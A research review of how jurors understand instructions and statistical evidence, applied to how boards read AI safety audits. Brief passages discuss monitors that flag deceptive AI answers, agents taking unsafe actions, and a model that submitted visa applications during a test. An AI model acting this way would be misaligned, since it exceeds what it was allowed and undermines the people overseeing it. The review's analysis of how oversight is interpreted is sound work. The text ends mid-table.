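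Question lists can change verdicts. In *Diverging Decisions?*, Burd, Hans and colleagues (2025) asked 267 people to read about a maid who was suing a former employer for suggesting to a potential new one that she was a thief. Some gave an overall verdict, with or without written reasons. The 71 who instead answered four yes-or-no questions that determined the result were much less likely to side with the maid. About 68% of them agreed that the employer had defamed her, and the same share agreed that the statement had injured her. But only 49% thought he had acted with malice or reckless disregard, and she needed all of these findings to win.

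People who give an overall verdict may skip over the weakest part of a claim, in which case the questions made them apply the law more strictly. Burd and her colleagues also consider seriously that separate questions might make decisions worse. According to the "story model", jurors assemble the evidence into a narrative and choose the verdict that fits it best, so answering questions one at a time could stop them from considering the evidence as a whole. The case had no agreed correct verdict, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

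Jurors may also ignore the list. Ogloff (1998) showed 545 people a two-and-a-half-hour trial and let them deliberate for up to two hours. The list did not improve comprehension, and recordings showed that few of the juries used it, though nobody had specifically directed them to. Similarly, when Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004) gave 20 mock juries a decision tree for DNA evidence, only two tried to work through it, and both gave up about halfway.

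A question list also cannot make up for a concept that jurors lack. Wiener and colleagues (2004) tested 665 people using a filmed death penalty case. A question list improved their comprehension, but plain-language instructions improved it more. Unlike the list, the instructions explained what a mitigating factor was.

### Notes, chronologies and early instructions

Note-taking could help jurors by keeping them attentive and by giving them a record to consult. Horowitz and Bordens (2002) tested the effect of writing alone by collecting any notes before asking 576 people what they remembered. Those who had taken notes still recalled more. Other experiments in the Scottish Government review found a larger benefit when people could keep their notes.

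But many people take poor notes. Hope, Eales and Mirashi (2014) gave some of their 58 participants a notebook with a separate section for each witness and each speech. This group remembered significantly more of a 35-minute trial than people with blank paper, who did only slightly better than people who took no notes. All three groups rated their own recall about equally, so their ratings would not have shown which method worked best.

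Taking notes may also help jurors apply what they hear. Horowitz and ForsterLee (2001) showed 195 people a civil trial with four plaintiffs whose claims differed in legal merit, so there was a correct answer about how much each should receive. A full transcript and the jurors' own notes both improved recall, but only note-taking helped juries reach the correct answer. The researchers suspected that the transcript was too long to navigate. Choosing what to write down probably also made jurors think about which evidence mattered.

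A chronology should help because jurors need the order of events to build a story. Burd and her colleagues cite experiments in which mock jurors' decisions followed the evidence more closely when it was presented in chronological order than when it was sorted by legal issue. The evidence for giving jurors a written chronology is weaker. Kelly (2010) found that students with a package that included a chronology, a flowchart and written directions recalled more facts than students with only a transcript, but the chronology's separate effect is unknown.

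Judges normally explain the law after the evidence, when jurors can no longer use it to decide what to listen for. Smith (1991) showed 125 people a two-and-a-half-hour homicide trial and gave them legal instructions before the evidence, after it, both times or never. Those who heard the instructions twice understood the law better than those who heard them only afterward, although comprehension was poor in every group. Hearing them only beforehand had no effect. Recall of the evidence did not improve either, perhaps because people understood too little of the law to organize the evidence around it.

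Smith asked people halfway through the trial whether they had formed a view. Those who had already been instructed on the law were less likely to have formed one, although lawyers had feared that early instructions would make jurors decide too soon.

ForsterLee and Horowitz (1997) found stronger effects in a 70-minute civil trial with 120 participants. Those who heard the law before the evidence remembered more of the evidence and were better at telling strong claims from weak ones, and those who also took notes did best. However, the comparison group heard the law between the evidence and the test, so the delay may explain some of its poorer recall.

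### Illustrations

An animation can help lay people understand legal directions. Brewer, Harvey and Semmler (2004) played about ten minutes of directions on self-defense to 189 law students and other adults. Some also saw an animation in which figures like crash-test dummies acted out the concepts. The animation made little difference to the law students, but it raised the other adults to the students' level on a combination of multiple-choice, paraphrase and application questions. This is one of the few studies in which an aid closed the gap between lay people and people with some training.

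Park and Feigenson (2013) showed 567 psychology students the lawyers' statements in a racial discrimination case, with slides from both sides, one side or neither. Slides helped the students remember what the lawyers said, especially when only one side had them. But slides also moved decisions toward the side that used them, and the students rated that side's lawyer as more competent. If an AI company presents charts at a board meeting and the critics of its safety work send a letter, the charts could sway the board in a similar way.

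### The law told through the facts of the case

English judges can explain the law through the events of the case. A judge can tell jurors what the prosecution has to prove about this particular defendant, instead of defining the burden of proof in general terms. If jurors think in stories, they should find such directions easier to absorb.

Nelson (2013), in *Directing Jurors in England and Wales*, randomly assigned nearly all of 102 mock jurors to one of three versions of the judge's closing speech in a filmed rape trial. One version gave 11 directions in general terms, mostly from the judges' official handbook. A second added facts from the case. The third, "narrativized" version also used storytelling language, which made clear who did what, addressed the jurors more personally and linked the points together. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

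| Test | General | With case facts | Narrativized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (paraphrase) | 42.2 | 44.9 | 62.8 |
| Recognition (multiple choice) | 57.2 | 61.8 | 73.3 |
| Application (new scenarios) | 65.0 | 69.3 | 71.7 |
| All questions | 54.8 | 58.7 | 69.3 |

Adding facts alone made no significant difference overall, but adding both facts and storytelling language did. According to the thesis's abstract, narrative specifically helped jurors apply the law, but the results chapter does not support that, because only recall and recognition improved significantly. The application questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would have produced a score of 50%, and a real but modest gain could easily have gone undetected. The narrativized version was also partly a rewrite, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to the story alone.

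The effects varied greatly between jury directions. Correct answers about the burden of proof rose from 64% with the general version to 89% with the narrativized one. But adding case facts without the storytelling language cut correct answers about the need for a unanimous verdict from 62% to 33%, apparently because the facts made even this simple rule harder to pick out.

### Aids for regulators and boards

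Question lists look like the best aid for a board or regulator, because they have the strongest evidence of helping jurors apply the law. A board committee formed under the December 2026 pledges could turn each of the company's minimum safety standards into a question, such as whether the auditors tested the version that the company intends to release. The chair would have to insist that members answer every question, since juries often ignored lists that nobody told them to use. Someone independent of the safety team should write the questions, because leaving out the question about the weakest control could change the decision. A court can take its questions from the law, but a board may have no agreed source for questions the standards don't cover.

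Early instruction should also be easy to adapt. Before they see the audit, directors could agree on what result would stop a release, and a regulator could publish its criteria before testing begins. Illustrations need more care. A neutral auditor can reasonably diagram how a monitoring system works, but a company that does so is in the same position as the lawyer with the slides.

Written copies and notes are less useful to people who already work from documents. The experiments compared them with listening to a judge or a witness once, but a regulator can reread a document. Copies and notes would still be useful at a spoken briefing, particularly a structured notebook with a section for each system or risk.

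Chronologies and narratives recount events, so they would suit an incident report, such as one on the Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during a test. A failure rate from thousands of test runs cannot be told as a story, and if a writer illustrates it with one dramatic failure, readers might remember that failure rather than the rate. Nelson's storyteller was a judge, whose role is to be impartial, whereas a company describing its own incident would be an interested party. A board also has no opposing lawyer to give a different account.

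## Surveys and recordings of real juries

Most people in the jury experiments knew that nobody would go to prison or pay damages because of their answers. Real jurors have stronger reasons to concentrate, and they can talk for hours before deciding. Researchers can question them after the trial or, very rarely, record what they say in the jury room.

### What jurors report and what they know

Most jurors believe they understood the judge. Trimboli (2008), in *Juror understanding of judicial instructions in criminal trials*, surveyed 1,225 jurors from 112 juries in New South Wales, Australia. McKimmie and colleagues report that 94.9% of them said they understood the instructions "mostly" or "completely". The Australian Institute of Criminology reports that 85.3% said they understood everything or nearly everything in the judge's summary of the evidence. In similar surveys, 85% of jurors in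 New Zealand called their instructions clear, and 94% in the United Kingdom said theirs were not difficult to follow. The director of the NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, which ran the Australian survey, called the survey's findings reassuring.

Answers to that survey's question about the meaning of "beyond reasonable doubt" suggest otherwise. *Mostly beyond reasonable doubt* (NSW Bar Association, 2008) reports that 22.9% of jurors took the phrase to mean "almost sure", 11.6% "very likely" and 10.1% "pretty likely". The last two groups, more than a fifth of people who had just served in criminal trials, therefore thought they could convict someone who was only likely to be guilty. Since only about 5% had reported a poor understanding of the instructions, most of these jurors must have thought they understood them.

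Tests of real jurors confirm the gap. In a survey by Saxton (1998), people who had served on civil juries in Wyoming correctly answered 58% of the questions about their instructions. *Real Jurors' Understanding of the Law in Real Cases* (Ellsworth, Reifman and Gusick, 1992) compared jurors with people who had been called but not chosen, or who had served in a different kind of case. The jurors understood fewer than half of their instructions. The judge's instructions helped them answer questions about procedure, but they knew no more than the others about the criminal law they had to apply.

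McKimmie and colleagues asked jurors in Brisbane to rate their understanding and to demonstrate it. On average, the jurors rated their understanding of "beyond reasonable doubt" at 6.64 out of 7, but only 13 of 33 could explain it acceptably. They did better on the burden of proof, which 20 of 33 explained correctly. Seven of the 13 who failed that question left it blank, which may reflect haste more than ignorance. Eleven jurors explained both concepts correctly and 11 explained neither.

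Court staff gave the survey to 151 jurors and fewer than a quarter returned it, so the sample is small and self-selected. Even if the 33 respondents had been a random sample, the true share of jurors who could explain reasonable doubt might be anywhere from a quarter to just over half. It is also unclear whether jurors who get the standard wrong tend to set it too high or too low. Those in Brisbane tended to demand no doubt at all, whereas many jurors in New South Wales set the standard too low.

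Jurors' confidence did not reliably predict their understanding. Those who felt they understood the burden of proof were somewhat more likely to explain it correctly (a correlation of 0.41), but there was no significant relationship for reasonable doubt.

Jurors who feel they understand the evidence may also stop examining it once they feel confident enough. McKimmie and colleagues expect such jurors to rely instead on shortcuts, such as judging by which side made more arguments. This would favor the prosecution in a criminal trial, because a juror who still has reasonable doubts has to acquit.

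The Brisbane jurors' answers fit this theory. Jurors who felt they understood the burden of proof found the prosecution more convincing and the defense less so, and they reported relying more on common sense. Differences in actual understanding did not explain the pattern. But the survey did not measure effort or individual verdicts. The cause could also run the other way, since jurors who found the prosecution's case overwhelming may have felt that the whole trial was clear. McKimmie and colleagues suggest warning jurors that people often misunderstand even simplified instructions. The summary of an AI evaluation could carry a similar warning, though nobody in this research tested whether such warnings work.

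### The Arizona recordings

Surveys also depend on what jurors noticed and remember. Diamond (2006), in *Beyond Fantasy and Nightmare*, points out that jurors may struggle to report even the time of their first vote, because it may be unclear whether a few nods counted as one. Recordings avoid this problem, but courts almost never permit them. Kalven and Zeisel, who ran the first major study of American juries, taped several civil deliberations. After someone played one of the tapes at a judicial conference, the uproar led to a law against recording federal juries for any purpose.

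The exception is the Arizona Jury Project. Arizona had begun to let civil jurors discuss the evidence during breaks in the trial, which courts traditionally forbid, and its judges wanted to know what difference this made. *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, by Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues, reports that the state's supreme court let researchers run an experiment and videotape 50 trials, including the deliberations. Diamond and colleagues later used the tapes to study how jurors handled the law, and found that allowing them to talk during breaks had no effect on how they did so.

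More than 95% of jurors agreed to take part. But every lawyer and party also had to agree, so the project obtained only 22% of the eligible trials. About half of these concerned car accidents, and most of the others concerned injuries. Awards ranged from $1,000 to $2.8 million, with a median of $25,500. Every juror had their own copy of the instructions, which averaged 17 pages.

The researchers transcribed 78,864 comments and identified those that drew on the judge's instructions, leaving out remarks that anyone watching the trial might have made, such as "I don't think it was his fault." They found 13,519 comments about the law, or 17.1% of the total. On 46 of the 50 juries, somebody read an instruction aloud, and 38 juries were discussing the substance of the law within ten minutes. These figures are evidence against the popular belief that jurors ignore the judge's instructions.

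Of the comments about the law, 79.2% were accurate and 16.0% were comprehension errors. Another 3.2% were errors of resistance, in which a juror understood a rule but rejected it, and the rest were ambiguous. In the median case 18.2% of comments about the law were wrong, and in the worst case 67.8% were.

An accuracy rate for comments differs from a test score because it covers only what jurors said. A juror who repeated the instructions without understanding them would count as accurate, and a juror who silently misunderstood them would not count at all. However, the researchers counted every error but left out many remarks that may have reflected correct understanding, so they may have overstated the error rate in jurors' comments.

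Diamond and colleagues traced the comprehension errors to three sources, and identified the awards that each had visibly changed.

| Source of error | Comments | Share of comprehension errors | Juries affected | Corrected | Awards changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 1,234 | 56.9% | 44 | 46.0% | 2 |
| Language | 601 | 27.7% | 46 | 49.1% | 1 |
| Structure | 334 | 15.4% | 16 | 44.6% | 4 |
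| All | 2,169 | 100% | 48 | 46.7% | 7 |

Other jurors made most of the corrections. The judge helped with some, usually by answering a written question. Fewer than 9% of all comments about the law were comprehension errors that nobody corrected.

Diamond and colleagues regard this as a good performance, and it is good compared with earlier tests. But only 32 of the juries found for the plaintiff, so the seven changed awards are more than a fifth of all awards. Some changes were tiny, such as an extra 1% for the time the plaintiffs had spent in court, but another jury increased its award by a third.

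### Omissions

Omission errors arose when the instructions did not cover something that jurors considered relevant, usually insurance. In an injury case, the jury has to decide what the injury cost the plaintiff, regardless of who will pay. Courts traditionally avoided mentioning insurance so that jurors would not think of it, but most jurors drive and already know about it. On 31 of the 50 juries, at least one juror discussed insurance without appearing to know that it was irrelevant.

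One juror reasoned that the defendant would not be paying personally, because otherwise there would have been no trial. Another jury wondered whether a young plaintiff who lived at home was still on his parents' insurance policy. Jurors often wanted to avoid paying someone whom an insurer had already compensated. This was sensible, but without guidance they had to guess at the facts, and their guesses varied from jury to jury.

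Lawyers' fees caused similar trouble. Jurors knew that the plaintiff's lawyer would probably take about a third of the award, and they had instructions to compensate the plaintiff fully, so many discussed whether to allow for the fee. One jury also reduced an award for lost wages because the plaintiff would have paid tax on them. Nobody had explained that the law did not permit this, and the jurors agreed it was only fair.

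Plain language would not have prevented these mistakes, because the instructions did not cover the points that jurors got wrong. Diamond and colleagues suggest telling jurors that anything missing from the judge's list of damages should not affect the award. On insurance, they also suggest explaining that jurors have no way of finding out who is covered or for how much.

Readers of AI evaluations probably fill gaps in the same way. If a report gives the rate at which a model wrote insecure code but does not mention human review, one director may assume that engineers check everything before release, while another assumes that nobody does. They could then vote differently even though both read the number correctly. The writer can prevent this by stating whether the figure includes review, but only if the writer anticipates the question. The Arizona results suggest finding out what readers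 discuss among themselves, since a writer may overlook questions that seem too obvious to mention.

### Language

Nearly half of the language errors involved ordinary words. In one case, a juror thought the jury could award money because a product was defective, even though it was not dangerous. The instruction required it to be both. Another juror pointed to the word "and" in the instruction and explained that burned food, for example, is defective but not dangerous. Jurors or the judge corrected three-quarters of such errors, often by pointing to the text.

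Technical meanings were harder to correct. One list of damages included "necessary medical care, treatment, and services rendered", and a jury thought "services rendered" included those of the plaintiff's lawyer. The jurors asked the judge, who told them to look at the page on damages. They had already read it, so they took the reply as confirmation and added a third to the award.

That phrase alone accounted for 176 of the 601 language errors because the jurors kept discussing it. The counts therefore reflect how long jurors discussed a point as well as how many things they misunderstood. Without those 176 comments, language would account for about 21% of comprehension errors instead of 27.7%, which strengthens the conclusion that language was not the main problem.

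The recordings also suggest a simple way to explain a technical standard, which is to contrast it with a familiar one that does not apply. In civil cases the plaintiff only has to show that a claim is more probably true than not, but jurors sometimes applied "reasonable doubt", which they knew from criminal trials. In 15 trials a lawyer contrasted the civil standard with a stricter one, and jurors on two of those juries got it wrong. In 19 trials the lawyers mentioned the civil standard without the contrast, and jurors on eight of those juries got it wrong. The difference could be due to chance, but it makes sense that the contrast would help.

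### Structure

Structural errors arose when jurors could not tell how separate instructions fitted together. Courts assemble the instructions from pages that the two sides propose, usually without explaining how the pages relate. In one case, the jury could hold an employer liable for negligent supervision only if it first found the employee liable for something else, but no single sentence made this clear. The jurors discussed the point for 83 minutes and had to ask the judge.

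The errors that changed four awards concerned shared fault. If a jury decides that a plaintiff suffered $10,000 of damage and was 20% at fault, it should write $10,000 on the form, and the court will reduce that to $8,000. Four juries instead worked backward from the amount they wanted the plaintiff to receive. In this example, a jury would have to write $12,500 to leave the plaintiff with $10,000. One jury accepted a juror's proposal to multiply by 1.2. That would produce $12,000 and leave the plaintiff with $9,600, which is less than the intended $10,000.

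No juror on these juries objected. Diamond and colleagues count this as a comprehension problem but acknowledge that jurors may instead think an injured person should recover medical costs even when partly to blame. If so, a clearer explanation of the calculation might not change what they do.

Structural errors were the rarest kind but changed the most awards. They are also a risk for AI audits, which may combine work by several teams. Suppose one chapter reports that an agent took unsafe actions in 2% of tests, and another reports that a monitor catches 90% of unsafe actions. A director needs to know whether the monitor was running when the 2% was measured, but both chapters could be clearly written and still omit this. If it was running, the 2% already includes the monitor's effect, and the director should not subtract it again.

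### Rules that jurors understood and rejected

Diamond and colleagues classified an error as resistance only when they had good evidence that the juror knew the rule. Jurors openly acknowledged the rule in only 31 comments. One juror began, "Now I know we're not supposed to consider this", before bringing up the lawyer's share of the award. More often, jurors returned to a subject after the judge had ruled it out or after several colleagues had corrected them. In one exchange, two jurors explained that the lawyer's fee was irrelevant, and a third replied that they still had to keep it in the back of their minds.

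The 50 juries made 438 comments of this kind, about 85% of them about insurance or lawyers' fees. The researchers found no verdict or award that resistance had explicitly changed. But jurors who wanted to defy the law had reason to do so quietly, so the recordings probably understate resistance. The recordings also come only from civil cases, and jurors may have more reason to resist the law when someone could go to prison.

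Resistance needs a different remedy from misunderstanding, because restating a rule more clearly will not persuade jurors who think it unfair. Diamond and colleagues propose telling jurors why the rule exists. Arizona and several other states have since begun instructing jurors that insurance is irrelevant, but without explaining why. It is not yet known whether an explanation would help.

Jurors were fairly good at ignoring evidence that a judge had excluded. In a sample of 13 trials, the researchers examined 234 occasions on which the judge upheld a lawyer's objection. Only 12 had revealed new information that might have influenced the jury. Jurors explicitly mentioned two of the objections, both during one witness's testimony, and most of that jury refused to use the excluded evidence. Lawyers in these trials rarely revealed anything damaging, so this was an easier test than a criminal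 trial in which jurors learn of an earlier conviction.

### Expert evidence and complex trials

Arizona jurors could also put written questions to witnesses. Hans reports that only 5.8% of their 257 questions to experts concerned credentials or experience, which suggests that they didn't judge experts mainly by status. A third were about causation, and others were about the basis for the expert's conclusions. In the recorded deliberations, jurors tried to assess whether the experts were right, and those who understood the evidence best tended to have the most influence.

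This is good evidence of effort, but a sensible question doesn't show that the juror understood the answer. Jurors also asked only about five questions per trial, so a few curious ones could have asked most of them.

Lempert reviewed 13 trials that were complex because of their length or subject, and in which scholars or journalists had closely examined how the jury coped. They included disputes over asbestos, polluted groundwater, junk bonds and competition law. He judged 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible and two hardly defensible. He thought juries that did not follow all the technical evidence could usually follow enough to decide rationally.

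Lempert mostly blamed the weaker verdicts on people other than the jurors. In the asbestos case, the plaintiffs' expert testified that the lung disease asbestosis gets worse over time. The defense called no witness to explain that its course varies, so the jury compensated every plaintiff as if they would all become as ill as the sickest. In the groundwater case, the jurors asked the judge what a question on the verdict form meant and received a confusing reply. They guessed wrong and gave inconsistent answers, and a court overturned their decision.

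Thirteen cases are too few to estimate how often juries fail, and the reasons these cases attracted attention may also make them unusual. "Defensible" is a lenient standard that depends on Lempert's own judgment. The cases are more useful for showing how failures happen. The asbestos jury understood what it heard but heard only half of the story. The same could easily happen to a board that hears only from the company's safety team.

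### Agreement between judges and juries

A larger body of research compares the jury's verdict with the one the judge would have given. Kalven and Zeisel found 78% agreement in 3,576 criminal trials and the same rate in about 4,000 civil ones. Later studies were smaller and mostly found similar rates. One found 75% agreement in 290 criminal trials. Heuer and Penrod found 74% in 77 criminal trials but only 63% in 67 civil ones. The Arizona project found 77% in 46 trials.

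Juries and judges seem to disagree mainly in close cases, where either verdict would be reasonable. In criminal trials, juries also tend to demand more evidence than judges, so when they disagree, the jury has usually acquitted someone the judge would have convicted. Several studies found that juries and judges disagree about as often in complex trials as in simple ones. Hans argues that if they disagreed because juries could not follow the evidence, disagreement would be more common in complex trials.

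That argument is weaker if complex evidence confuses judges too. A confused judge and a confused jury could still agree most of the time, because verdicts are not evenly split between conviction and acquittal. Suppose judges and juries each convicted in 80% of cases, independently of each other. They would both convict in 64% of cases and both acquit in 4%, so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. An agreement rate of 78% is only 10 percentage points higher.

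Judges and juries can also agree for reasons other than understanding. Diamond and colleagues mention that jurors may share the values behind the law without grasping the instructions, or may pick up the judge's opinion from his or her manner. In Arizona, judges agreed with most verdicts even though 48 of the 50 juries made comprehension errors. Comparing only who won would also miss all seven awards changed by errors, because those errors affected only the amount.

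### Why the laboratory and the courtroom disagree

In laboratory tests, people have often missed a third to a half of the questions about pattern instructions, whereas four out of five comments in Arizona were accurate. Education is unlikely to explain the difference. About a third of the people called for jury service in Tucson, where the project took place, had a college degree, which is a smaller share than in comparable studies in Illinois and Connecticut.

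Part of the gap comes from how knowledge was measured. A test includes questions a juror would prefer to avoid, but in deliberation people choose what to talk about, and those who know more may talk more. The Arizona juries never mentioned a quarter of the case-specific topics legally relevant to their decisions, and the tapes can't show what they would have said about them. So 79% accuracy in Arizona and 58% in Wyoming could both describe jurors with much the same knowledge.

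Groups can also correct their members, which a test of individuals cannot show. Hans and her colleagues found in a mock trial about mitochondrial DNA that deliberation helped less educated jurors most. But deliberation alone is probably not enough. In Ellsworth's study, mock juries had no copy of the instructions, and only 51% of what they said about the instructions was correct. That study is a closer comparison with Arizona than any written test because it also scored what jurors said to one another. Access to written instructions may explain much of the difference from the Arizona results, although the cases differed too.

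Jurors who have a written copy can settle an argument by pointing to a word, as in the faulty product case. A questionnaire after the trial would not measure that benefit, which may be another reason written copies have sometimes made little difference to test scores.

The Arizona cases may also have been relatively straightforward, as the trial consultant Susan Fillichio suspected in ABA Journal's *Jurors take instructions seriously, but do they understand them?* She said that she saw more misapplied law in mock trials and interviews with jurors, and that jurors struggle more with patents and complicated business disputes. An extreme example is the first corruption trial of Rod Blagojevich, a former governor of Illinois. The jury received more than 100 pages of instructions for 24 charges, spent several days trying to understand them, and reached a verdict on only one charge.

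Within the Arizona sample, however, juries with longer or more difficult instructions did not make a higher proportion of errors. They talked more about the law and made more correct comments as well as more mistakes. Complexity seems to have had a narrower effect. All the errors about how claims, liability and damages fit together came from the half of the cases that involved several claims, shared fault or something similar.

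An experiment can show whether a particular wording helps, because everything else stays the same, and it can test people who would otherwise stay silent. The Arizona recordings revealed that jurors kept talking about insurance, which a test based only on the text of the instructions would have missed, but they cannot show what a better instruction would have achieved. A board that discusses an AI audit with the document on the table is probably more like the Arizona juries, while a legislator who hears the same findings once at a briefing is more like the people in the laboratory.

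## Experiments with scientific and statistical testimony

The Arizona jurors could settle many arguments about the law by pointing to a word in the judge's instructions. Arguments about an expert's number are harder to settle that way, because jurors can read the number correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. According to Hans, surveyed jurors name statistics and probabilities among the hardest evidence to understand.

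### What a match proves

When an expert testifies that a defendant's DNA matches DNA from a crime scene, jurors need to know how likely a coincidental match is. The random match probability is the chance that a randomly chosen, unrelated person would also match. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000, and 100,000 people besides the defendant could have left the DNA. About 100 of them would match by coincidence. If no other evidence points to the defendant, he is one of about 101 people who match, so there is roughly a 1% chance that he is the source.

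People can mistake the 0.1% chance that an innocent person would match for the chance that a person who matches is innocent, and so put the probability of guilt at 99.9%. Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, named this error the prosecutor's fallacy, after an experienced prosecutor insisted to one of them that it was the way to calculate guilt. They explain it with an example about briefcases. If every lawyer owns a briefcase and only a tenth of the population does, a briefcase owner still doesn't have a 90% chance of being a lawyer, because so few people are lawyers.

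The opposite mistake, the defense attorney's fallacy, is to dismiss the match as worthless because 100 other people would match too. Before the test, the defendant was one of 100,001 possible sources, and after it he is one of about 101. The match is therefore strong evidence against him, though far from enough to convict him.

Bayes' rule gives the general calculation:

odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

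The likelihood ratio is the probability of a match if the defendant is the source, divided by the probability of a match if he is not. Here it is 1 ÷ 0.001, or 1,000, provided the laboratory makes no mistakes. The match therefore raises the odds that he is the source from 1:100,000 to 1:100. But if other evidence had already narrowed the possible sources to ten equally likely people, the match would raise the odds from 1:9 to 1,000:9, a probability above 99%. The DNA expert can supply the likelihood ratio, but the jury has to judge the rest of the evidence.

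Courts seldom ask jurors to do this calculation. Science News' *Courts’ use of statistics should be put on trial* quotes the mathematician Norman Fenton and his colleagues, who consider Bayes' rule well suited to legal reasoning but say it has had minimal impact on legal practice outside paternity cases.

### The same sum for an AI alarm

When deception is rare, even an accurate alarm for deceptive answers can flag mostly honest ones. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers is deceptive, and an alarm catches 95% of the deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 answers, it flags 95 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones, so 8.7% of the flagged answers are deceptive.

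A director commits the prosecutor's fallacy by concluding from a 1% false alarm rate that a flagged answer is 99% likely to be deceptive. It is the opposite mistake to conclude that the alarm is useless because more than nine in ten flags are false. A flagged answer is still 87 times as likely to be deceptive as one picked at random, so a human reviewer can use the flags to decide where to look.

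The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Share of answers that are deceptive | Share of flagged answers that are deceptive |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

The alarm is equally good in every row. If a company tested it on a set where half the answers were deceptive, the company could truthfully report that 99% of the flags were correct, and a reader could easily expect the same rate after release. The base rate in ordinary use is also hard to measure, because deceptive answers are hard to find without the alarm. An honest report might have to give a range of base rates, as the table does.

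### How often people make these mistakes

Thompson and Schumann gave 144 students a description of a man whom police had arrested near a robbed liquor store. On average, the students estimated a 25% chance that he was guilty. They then learned that his hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the robber's ski mask. Half of them read that there was only a 2% chance of such a match if he was innocent. The others read that 2% of people had such hair, or about 20,000 people in a city of a million.

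These are two ways of giving the same information, but 22% of the first group concluded that the man was exactly 98% likely to be guilty, compared with 4% of the second. On average, the first group put the probability of guilt at 72% and the second put it at 53%. More people ignored the match in the second group (17%) than in the first (8%), although that difference could be due to chance.

Both groups were too cautious on average. If the students had applied Bayes' rule to their own first estimates, their average would have been 93%. In a second experiment, 73 students read about a detective who thought a suspect was 10% likely to be guilty and then learned that the suspect and the killer shared a blood type found in 1% of people. The estimate should have risen to 92%, but on average the students would have raised it only to 28%. They had also read a short argument for each fallacy. Fifty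 of them accepted the defense's argument, 21 accepted the prosecution's, and only 16 saw that both were wrong.

These experiments counted people as committing the prosecutor's fallacy only if they gave the exact figure it produces, so they missed people who were influenced by it but gave a different figure. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) reviewed other studies, in which between 0.3% and 8% of people appeared to commit the fallacy. Most experiments with DNA matches found that people gave the matches too little weight, which is some evidence against the common fear that impressive numbers overwhelm juries.

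### Frequencies, probabilities and words

A match probability of 0.001 impresses people more than "1 in 1,000". Hans suggests that people pay attention to the 1 and neglect the 1,000. Experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Koehler suggest another reason, that people give a match less weight when the wording helps them imagine somebody else who would match. Someone who wanted an AI system's failures to sound rare could therefore report the failure rate as a decimal, while a critic could report the number of affected users.

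Neither choice is wrong, so the best protection is probably to give both the rate and the counts. Kaye and colleagues list an experiment by Lindsey and others (2003) in which people came closer to the correct probability when they were given the expected numbers of true and false matches. The alarm example above uses the same method, which works because the reader can compare 95 with 999 instead of applying Bayes' rule.

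Many forensic scientists prefer to report the likelihood ratio, because it describes the strength of the evidence without implying anything about guilt. British forensic laboratories also have a verbal scale for it. A ratio of up to 10 is "weak or limited" support, 100 to 1,000 is "moderately strong" and more than a million is "extremely strong". Thompson and Newman (2015), in *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics*, compared the numerical and verbal likelihood ratios with random match probabilities. They recruited 541 people online and gave them a case with either a DNA match or a matching shoeprint.

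People who received stronger DNA evidence were more willing to convict, whichever format the expert used. With shoeprints, only those who received random match probabilities responded to the strength of the evidence. Given how likely they thought a coincidence, a laboratory error or a frame-up was, people gave DNA about the right weight but shoeprints too little. They evidently brought their own opinion of each technique to the case. A new method for detecting deception in AI models might get too little weight for the same reason, or too much if people confuse it with something they already trust.

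Laboratory error limits the strength of DNA evidence. If a laboratory wrongly reports a match 2% of the time, the likelihood ratio can't be much above 50, even if only one person in a billion shares the DNA profile. In an experiment by Koehler and colleagues (1995), mock jurors who heard only the tiny random match probability convicted twice as often as those who also heard about laboratory error. Grading errors limit AI tests in a similar way. If human graders mislabel one test answer in 100, the test can't show that an alarm has a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

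People sometimes treat weak evidence for a claim as evidence against it. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) gave 494 people a summary of a theft trial in which the expert's evidence slightly, moderately or strongly supported guilt. The weak evidence should have made people slightly more confident that the defendant was guilty, but it tended to make them less confident, especially if the expert used words instead of numbers. A second experiment with 411 people found the same effect, though not for evidence that weakly supported innocence. People may expect the prosecution to have strong evidence, and so take "weak support" as a sign that it has nothing better.

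NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports* gives an example of such a statement, in which the evidence is 4.5 times more likely if one explanation is true than if the other is. A ratio of 4.5 would raise a 25% probability to 60%, and few people would call that weak evidence. An auditor who reported "limited evidence" that a model hides its intentions might accidentally reassure a board in the same way, so it would be safer to state which conclusion the evidence supports and how strongly.

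Judges have tried to tone down firearms testimony by restricting how examiners may describe a match between a bullet and a gun. *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models* (Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two experiments by Garrett and colleagues (2020) that tested such restrictions on people. Every phrase that declared a match led to more guilty verdicts than an inconclusive result, and cautious wording did little to reduce this effect. Only the much weaker statement that the gun "cannot be excluded" led to significantly fewer guilty verdicts. People seem to notice whether the examiner declared a match and pay little attention to the qualifications.

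Some of the disappointing results with likelihood ratios may be due to a lack of explanation. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) point out in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?* that most earlier experiments never told people what a likelihood ratio means. Most also used written testimony, although witnesses usually speak. The results therefore show what happens when an expert states an unfamiliar number without explaining it. A good expert who did explain it might do better.

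### A DNA trial with 480 jurors

The most realistic experiment on such evidence took place in a courthouse in Wilmington, Delaware. For *Science in the Jury Box*, Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007) recruited 480 people who had arrived for jury service but were not needed. The participants watched a 70-minute filmed trial and deliberated in 60 juries of eight.

The main evidence was that two hairs in a bank robber's sweatshirt matched the defendant's mitochondrial DNA. People inherit this DNA only from their mothers, and everyone in the same maternal line shares it, so it identifies people much less precisely than ordinary DNA. An FBI expert testified that the test excluded 99.98% of white men and left about six possible sources in the area. The defense's expert also counted near matches and arrived at 57 possible sources.

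On eight questions about the science, jurors averaged 5.6 correct answers before deliberating and 5.8 afterward. The increase was statistically significant but very small, and it varied by question. The table shows the percentage of jurors who answered correctly on each of five questions.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Which kind of DNA identifies people better? (ordinary) | 89 | 89 |
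| Does mitochondrial DNA come from both parents? (no) | 84 | 89 |
| Does the test compare about 600 base pairs? (yes) | 58 | 69 |
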